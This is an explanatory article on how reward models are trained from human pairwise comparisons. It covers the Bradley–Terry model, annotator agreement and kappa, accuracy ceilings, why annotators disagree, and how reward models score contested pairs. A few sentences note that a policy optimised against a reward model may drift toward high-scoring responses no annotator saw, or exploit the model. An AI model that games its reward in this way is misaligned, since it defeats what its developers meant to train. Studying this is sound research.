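# The reliability of reward models trained on human comparisons

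## How human comparisons become a training signal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two AI-written responses and chooses the better one. After training, the reward model scores responses that nobody has read, and developers use the scores to train a language model, called the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

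Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning from human comparisons to two papers from 2011 that inferred a goal from people's choices between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. Researchers tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to text. It is attractive because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, but most people can tell which of two they prefer, often when they couldn't have written either.

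### From one choice to a score

Nathan Lambert gives a toy example in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. An annotator compares two responses about the capital of France and picks "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower" over "Paris."

Each training record contains the prompt, the two responses and which one the annotator preferred. It leaves out the annotator's reasons and, usually, the strength of the preference. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, describes early work at Anthropic that collected choices on an eight-point scale, from strongly A to strongly B, then reduced them to a winner and a loser before training. The preferred response may also be incorrect, since the annotator would have to pick one even if both were wrong, and the record would look the same.

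*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the project in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so some 33,000 prompts produced many comparisons. These comparisons were far from independent because each response appeared in several pairs, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. The team fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item.

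To build the reward model, developers take a language model that can already write (the base model) and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started the new layer from random values, so the scores were close to meaningless at first. Training has to make the scores match the annotators' choices, which requires a rule connecting scores to choices.

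Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring B to A depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give B a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The gap is the logarithm of B's odds of winning.

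Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the untrained model happens to give A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.1. The gap is −0.3, which amounts to a 43% chance for the response that won, and the loss is 0.85. Training raises B's score and lowers A's. Once B leads by 1, the loss is down to 0.31. The size of the correction shrinks along the way, since it is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome:

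| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the annotator's choice | Loss | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The correction never quite reaches zero, so training on a single comparison would keep widening the gap between the two scores forever. Contrary choices limit the gap. If 73 of 100 annotators chose B and 27 chose A, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of about 0.995, the natural logarithm of 73/27. But when only one annotator sees each pair, the training data doesn't include that 73% directly, and the model has to learn the uncertainty from similar pairs where annotators made the opposite choice.

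The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that human preferences fit a single scale, on which the gaps between scores add up. If B beats A 73% of the time and C beats B 73% of the time, then C must beat A 88% of the time. Human choices need not follow this pattern. An annotator could prefer B to A because it has more detail, C to B because it is more accurate, and A to C because it is shorter, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. Lambert also notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, and have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one. The formula also has no term for the annotator's identity, so the gap is zero both when everyone is indifferent between two responses and when two equally large groups strongly prefer opposite ones.

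### Why a score means nothing on its own

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to the Paris question keeps these differences the same, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. The shift can also vary by prompt. Adding 10 for that prompt and subtracting 50 for the next would fit the comparisons equally well.

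So a score of 3 does not mean that a response is good, or that it is better than a response to another prompt that scored 1. OpenAI's teams set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers written by their contractors. This sets one constant for the whole dataset but not the level for each prompt, which comparisons within a prompt cannot reveal. A developer who discards all training examples that score below a fixed threshold relies on information that the annotators never supplied.

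The comparison data constrain the size of the gaps between scores, at least to the extent that the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. Doubling every score would change the predicted probability that one response is preferred over another from, for example, 73% to 88%.

### Two ways to use the scores

Kaufmann and colleagues give two practical reasons for having a separate reward model. Developers can test it in isolation before anything depends on it, and they can apply it to prompts that have no human labels, which reduces the amount of labeling needed.

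The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, say 16, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so their scale and arbitrary zero point have no effect. A larger n makes a high top score more likely, whether because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it.

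Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in both OpenAI projects) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This repeats over many prompts; InstructGPT used about 31,000, with no human labels on any of them. Left to itself the process would chase the score wherever it led, and developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

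$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing it to the starting model's. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write a response, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the response loses about 0.3 points of reward.

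Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into one type of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some support. The arbitrary level of the scores for each prompt also drops out of this calculation, since it adds the same amount to the average whatever the policy does. The scale still matters, because doubling all the scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. A reward model that overstates the differences between responses therefore weakens the penalty.

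The method worked very well for its time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They cautioned that the procedure had fitted the model to the stated preferences of one group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

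Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and applies a pairwise loss to the policy, making chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, training a policy directly on feedback was rare for a long time and became popular again mainly with language models.

### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

The reinforcement-learning objective does not require the reward to come from a model of human choices, and by 2026 developers have several other sources. For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the preference model by checking the answer against a known solution or running the tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a correctness check does not determine how much to reward style, consistency or length.

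Open-ended tasks have no such check, so developers increasingly use written rubrics for them. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "names the capital" or "gives no false dates". An AI verifier marks each criterion as passed or failed. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the reward is the share of criteria passed, so a response that passes four out of five gets 0.8. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give a more general form in which some criteria count more than others. They say one advantage of rubrics is that a person can read why a response got its score, which is not possible when a reward model outputs only a number.

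The other large change is the use of AI judges. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), by the chip company NVIDIA, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. NVIDIA had explained the choice in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing earlier papers that found such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. The judge still depends indirectly on human choices, because NVIDIA trained it largely on human comparisons from its HelpSteer3 dataset and from Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers.

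*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has dropped conventional reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek uses rubrics, with the policy itself as judge, and it reports better performance from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The method still depends on human annotations, and each label has more influence when there are few of them.

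Other leading laboratories still appear to use human comparisons, though their statements on the subject are very brief. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 briefly mentions crowd workers who help improve the models through "preference selection" and other tasks, but it gives no numbers and does not describe their instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for the later stages of training. OpenAI refers to information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" for GPT-5.6, which may or may not include comparisons.

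Part of the reason for this silence is commercial. Laboratories mostly buy comparisons from specialist vendors. In Lambert's account, a small contract costs about half a million dollars and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard much of the early data. The default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Laboratories also normally keep their instructions to annotators private. These can run to many pages and do much to determine what counts as "better". OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models is also unknown.

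Outsiders cannot check whether a finished commercial model reflects what its annotators were supposed to reward. Most of what researchers know about the reliability of reward models comes from public datasets and older projects whose developers published the details. Researchers can only infer whether these findings apply to the largest current systems.

### What "reliable" has to cover

Errors can enter at each step between the annotator's comparison and the trained policy, and a reward model that is reliable at one step may fail at the next. We can distinguish the steps by asking four questions.

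If a second annotator would have chosen "Paris." over the longer answer, or the first annotator would have done so a week later, the recorded preference for the longer answer is partly due to chance. But repeatable labels aren't necessarily good ones, since annotators who always chose the longer response would agree perfectly.

The fitted model can depend on arbitrary choices, including the random starting values of the new output layer and the choice of base model. Two teams with identical comparisons could therefore end up with reward models that rank the same responses differently.

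A reliable reward model should rank responses the same way after irrelevant changes. If it scores response B above response A, it should still do so when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. A reward model can fail this test even if it matches annotators on fresh comparisons, when those comparisons share the wording patterns of its training data.

A reward model may become unreliable when a policy is optimised against it. Annotators judged only responses that existing models had written, but optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be a kind of response that no annotator saw.

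## Measuring how often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

A comparison judged by one annotator doesn't show whether a second would have made the same choice. To measure agreement, a team has to pay more than one annotator to judge the same comparison. That money could buy new comparisons instead, so most teams repeat only a small part of their data. In their summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier OpenAI project that sent 5% of its questions to five annotators each. The agreement rate is the share of these shared comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response.

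To measure self-consistency, the team shows an annotator the same comparison again later, with the earlier choice hidden. Ideally, the team swaps the order of the two responses the second time, because an annotator who always picks the response on the right would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in only 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whatever they read last. The team could not tell which explanation was right. Showing the same pairs in both orders would have separated the two.

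### Agreement and chance

Two annotators who choose at random between two responses agree half the time, so 73% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa rescales the agreement rate so that chance agreement counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate we would expect if the two annotators kept their overall habits but chose independently of each other. If both choose the first response 80% of the time, $p_e$ is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The same agreement rate can then give very different kappas:

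| In 200 comparisons | Choices split 50/50 | Both annotators choose the first response 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first response | 73 | 133 |
| Both choose the second response | 73 | 13 |
| They choose differently | 54 | 54 |
| Agreement rate | 73% | 73% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Whether the kappa of 0.16 indicates unreliable labels depends on why annotators chose the first response so often. If the interface always put the stronger model's response first, shuffling the order would bring the choices back to 50/50 and raise kappa to 0.46 without changing anyone's judgments. If annotators favored whichever response came first, shuffling would not help, and the low kappa would be a valid sign of unreliable labels. When the choices split evenly, kappa equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond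 the agreement rate.

Kappa can also be very low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators vetted 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0. For this reason, *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends always reporting kappa together with the raw percentage of agreement.

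### Agreement rates up to 2024

Ziegler's team asked annotators to pick the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. Pairs of annotators agreed 38% of the time when choosing the most positive continuation of a story and 46% when choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. Two of the researchers labelled 100 questions from each task and agreed with each other on 62% and 61%, respectively. (The paper's main text gives the 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and annotators, but the appendix, which reports every kind of pair, lists them as agreement between annotators.) Corrected for chance, the researchers' rates give a kappa of about 0.49, close to the kappa for 73% agreement with two options. The annotators' kappas are only 0.17 for stories and 0.28 for summaries.

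Later projects mostly asked annotators to choose between two responses. Besides the two OpenAI projects from 2020 and 2022, three papers report agreement rates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant, *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety, and *RMB* (2024) presents a benchmark for reward models.

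| Project | Whose choices, on what | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other, training data | 72% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who labelled the training data | 72.6% |
| | Separate annotators, hired without a screening test | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
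| *Safe RLHF* | Annotators, one overall preference | 61.7% |
| | Annotators, helpfulness alone | 69.0% |
| | Annotators, safety alone | 66.5% |
| *RMB* | Annotators, helpfulness | 70% |
| | Annotators, harmlessness | 86% |

The summarisation researchers agreed with each other no more often than their annotators did, which suggests that the disagreement was not simply due to careless hired workers. Agreement depended heavily on which summaries were being compared. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one was written by a person and the other was a rather random sample from a weaker model. On comparisons they had discussed with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Those judgments were no longer independent, so the 95% is not an agreement rate in the usual sense, but it does suggest that people can settle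 much of their disagreement by talking, whether because one had overlooked something or because one gave in.

Annotators may agree less often as RLHF improves the policy, because two responses from a well-trained policy tend to be close in quality. Annotators in the same project agreed 69% of the time on pairs from a small model trained only to imitate human summaries, but about 60% of the time on pairs from the larger policy trained with human feedback. The second figure has a standard error of six points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, an agreement rate measured at the start of a project may overstate agreement by the end.

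The Anthropic figure is low partly because crowdworkers mostly used their own intuitions about what counts as helpful or harmful, and because the team selected them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement. The estimate also comes from only about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

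Agreement rates also depend on how ties are treated. Stiennon's team left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs and could call the responses equal. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group had a preference and the other called the responses equal, so dropping the ties would have removed most of the disagreement.

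### Newer datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, which supplied human comparisons for the company's AI judge, has three to five annotators per comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 over some 40,000 comparisons, far above anything in the table. This is partly because it uses a weighted kappa, which penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. Annotators graded their preferences from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Votes of 1 and 3 favour the same response, but they lower this kappa at least as much as votes of −1 and 1, which favour different responses.

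The larger reason is that the team calculated kappa after filtering the votes for agreement. For each comparison, it kept the three votes closest to one another, and it discarded the comparison if even these were more than two points apart. If five annotators vote −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, for example, the closest three are 1, 2 and 2. The dataset then records a clear preference for the second response and leaves out the votes of the two people who thought the first was clearly better.

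The same group's figures for its earlier dataset show roughly how much this filter can raise measured agreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured a weighted kappa of 0.489 on the raw votes and 0.843 after the same filter. Removing comparisons whose average vote rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The annotators and their judgments were the same throughout. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found even lower weighted kappas, 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

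Such filtering makes sense if disagreement is mostly error. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built a dataset on the opposite view. Their dataset, Community Alignment, was collected at Meta and has 233,319 comparisons from five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Each annotator chose among four responses, most of which a model had written to represent diverse values, so high agreement would be slightly worrying because it could mean the comparisons had missed real differences in what people value.

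The team therefore checked for careless work by planting tests in which only one of four responses was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other three might be a text about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Annotators should pass these tests whatever their political or religious views. The team removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed these or other quality checks.

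Ten votes also show roughly how opinion splits on a single comparison, which two votes cannot. Even with ten votes, if 70% of the population prefers a response, the share who prefer it in the sample has a standard error of about 14 points.

In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of language models' social intelligence, three annotators each chose one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.2% of the items, exactly two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%. When exactly two agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so the agreement rate between two annotators is about 57%. With a chance rate of 25%, that gives a kappa of 0.42, or less if annotators used some labels much more than others.

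### The same person three days later

Self-consistency figures for comparisons of AI responses are much rarer. One comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants judged pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both responses, one with access to personal facts and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

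The annotators preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some of the mismatches may come from annotators who had a preference the first time and none the second.

The study is small. The 95% interval would run from about 57% to 77% even if the 75 comparisons were independent, and they are not fully independent because only ten people made them. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. However, the researchers had selected pairs in which the personal facts substantially changed the response, so people were not changing their minds between near-identical texts. Because of the result, the team used only the strong preferences for its reward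 model.

Studies of ratings also find that people are inconsistent. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators answered some test questions twice, knowingly or not, and gave the same rating 82% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.69 between an annotator's first and second ratings and 0.59 between different annotators. One annotator in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) rated the same images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) mentions a person in the PRISM dataset who gave the same response scores of 87 and 54.

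Self-consistency helps to interpret the agreement rate between annotators. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time and with themselves 95% of the time, their disagreement comes mostly from stable differences in preference. If both figures are 73%, random variation within each person could explain all of the disagreement. The October study does not allow this comparison, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

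### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any reward model can predict a new annotator's choice. If 70% of annotators prefer response B, the best prediction is B, and it will be wrong for the other 30%. The accuracy ceiling is the accuracy of this best prediction, averaged over all comparisons.

The agreement rate does not determine the ceiling exactly, but it does set limits. For one comparison, let $m$ be the share of annotators on the majority side. Two annotators picked at random agree if both side with the majority or both side against it, which has probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Now let $\delta = 2m - 1$ be the majority's lead, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Averaging over comparisons gives

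$$A = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[\delta^2]}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[\delta]}{2}$$

where $A$ is the agreement rate. Since $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than $\delta$ itself, so the ceiling is at least $A$. And the average of $\delta$ is at most the square root of the average of $\delta^2$, which gives the upper limit:

$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

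If two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting an annotator's choice is between 73% and 84%. The limit is 84% if every comparison splits annotators 84 to 16, and 73% if they are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, where no model can do better than chance. With 63% agreement, the limit is between 63% and 75%.

A reward model can therefore predict an annotator's choices better than a second annotator does, because the second annotator has quirks and the model can learn to predict the majority. On one set of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that two annotators agreed 68.6% of the time, their larger reward model agreed with an annotator 70.8% of the time, and the majority choice of at least three other annotators did so 74.4% of the time. The formula gives a ceiling between 69% and 80% for this set, and the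 majority's result suggests that the ceiling is at least about 74%, allowing for sampling error.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other or with themselves. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the annotators they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, almost exactly those annotators' agreement rate of 72.6%, but the ceiling could have been as high as 84%. Similarly, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% self-consistency rate. If we set ties aside, people who repeat their own choices 73.9% of the time could be predictable up to 85% of the time.

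The derivation assumes two options and interchangeable annotators, meaning that each choice is an independent draw from one population and the model has no information about who is choosing. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls this an idealised setting and notes that most people who train reward models rely on it, often unconsciously. A model with information about the annotator's tastes can exceed the upper limit. The formula also fits the Anthropic figure badly, because that figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. If each group were unanimous but the two often disagreed, a model could predict the crowdworkers perfectly. The lower limit of 63% would still hold in that case, but the upper limit of 75% would not.

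The ceiling is also higher when the test label is a majority vote, because voting removes some of the individual variation that the model cannot predict. Suppose again that every comparison splits annotators 84 to 16. The best prediction matches a single annotator 84% of the time, the majority of three 93% of the time, and the majority of five 97% of the time. Voting does not raise the ceiling for comparisons that split the population evenly, because the majority of three is then as random as one person's choice. A test set that leaves out contested comparisons, as the HelpSteer filter does, can have a ceiling close to 100% even when the original annotators often disagreed.

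## Finding out why annotators disagree

When two annotators choose different responses, the right remedy depends on why they disagree. If one of them overlooked a factual error, someone should correct the label. If one likes short answers and the other likes long ones, both labels are accurate, and changing either would falsify the data. If the prompt could mean two things, the developer should rewrite it. If neither annotator had a preference, the labels don't show what people want.

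*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only from systematic variation. The sources also interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently, and their disagreement can look like a clash of values.

### Which check reveals which cause

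A team can look for mistakes by asking annotators to review their own labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote their reasons. In a second round, each annotator read everyone's labels and reasons and marked the ones they accepted. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

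A written reason is weak evidence of a firm preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses. In 200 cases, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected only 18 times. Their justification drew on the rejected response in 42 cases and on the one they had picked in 69, so some people remembered their choice without reporting the swap. The swap was easy to miss because the page showed only one response at that point.

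To test whether unclear prompts cause disagreement, researchers can supply the missing information and see whether annotators agree more often. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Contextualized Evaluations* by adding answers to follow-up questions. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. When annotators judged the same responses with context, the share of judgments that matched the majority was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than without it, depending on which models had written the responses, but none of these increases was statistically significant. The procedure may also explain some of the increase, since annotators who saw the context had to check each response against a list of requirements before judging. Even with the context, at least a quarter of judgments went against the majority, so unclear prompts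 were probably not the main cause of disagreement.

Unclear criteria are harder to detect. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. A team would have to interview annotators or analyse whether particular items work differently for different groups.

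Differences in taste or values should remain after all of these checks, and may be partly predictable from who the annotators are. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. People who had seen more toxic content online gave higher ratings, while annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Both figures are low partly because most of the variation was between prompts, which ranged from harmless to very dangerous. Random slips would not produce these links between traits and ratings, although differing ideas of what "harmful" means could.

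To find out whether an annotator has a settled opinion, a team has to ask the same question again, either verbatim or reworded. The table shows the results we would expect from each cause of disagreement.

| Cause | Same annotator judges the pair again | Annotators read each other's reasons | Someone supplies the missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Often chooses differently | Withdraws the label | Little change |
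| Taste or values | Repeats the choice | Keeps the label | Little change |
| Unclear prompt or criterion | Repeats the choice if the reading stays the same | Discovers the other reading | Agreement rises |
| No settled opinion | Choice varies | May give in to the others | Hard to predict |

### What annotators split over

*Diverging Preferences* examines why kappas are low in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four annotators from a pool of 189. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five annotators from a pool of about 1,000. The HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. They also restored the contested pairs that NVIDIA had filtered out.

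"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" calls a pair of responses diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

These percentages alone do not prove that people want different things. Suppose one response in each pair is plainly better, but each annotator carelessly picks the wrong one 10% of the time. With four annotators, 34% of pairs would still have a split vote. To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers had to read the responses.

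They developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then independently coded another 50 pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What annotators may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
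| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the model supposedly can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
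| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a false statement or broken output matters, if they notice it | 14% | 24% |

For example, in one MultiPref prompt, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. In a HelpSteer2 prompt, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable ways to follow the instruction.

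The researchers concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or unclear prompts, and that individual preferences explained most disagreements better than annotator error did. A developer who treats the minority vote as noise therefore usually discards a real preference.

The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. The researchers inferred the annotators' reasons from the texts without asking them, and their agreement on the causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also coded only diverging pairs. Responses often differ in length, so without a count for pairs on which annotators agreed, we can't tell whether length differences are more common when annotators disagree. The method would also miss wrong clicks, because they can't be detected from the responses, and the "errors" row covers only errors in the responses themselves.

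### Reward models on divided pairs

The same researchers tested how reward models score pairs that annotators disagree on. They trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and tested them on 500 new comparisons from each dataset. Ideally, the gap between a pair's two scores would be large when annotators agree and small when they are split.

In practice, the gap between the two responses' scores was large both when annotators agreed and when they strongly disagreed. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, gave scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. A policy trained on such scores would get almost as much reward for a response that divides people as for one that everyone prefers.

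Training on every individual vote, rather than on majority labels that hide the minority's votes, did little to help reward models distinguish pairs on which annotators disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. On MultiPref, it reduced the Bradley–Terry model's average confidence in its preferred response from 79% to 67% for pairs on which annotators agreed, but the model became no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

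The researchers measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly drawn divided pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly drawn pair with high agreement. Guessing would give 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and the version trained on all votes scored 0.438 and 0.489. A much larger NVIDIA reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.400 on MultiPref. All of these results are below 0.5, so a small score gap did not indicate that people were divided.

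To fix this, the researchers had the reward model predict two numbers for each response: a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which represents how much annotators differ about it. The difference between two rewards then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people's tendency to give similar responses similar rewards. A difference in reward between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Training adjusts the model until the predicted share of each verdict matches the annotators' votes.

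Suppose the two means are equal. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split equally between A and B. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

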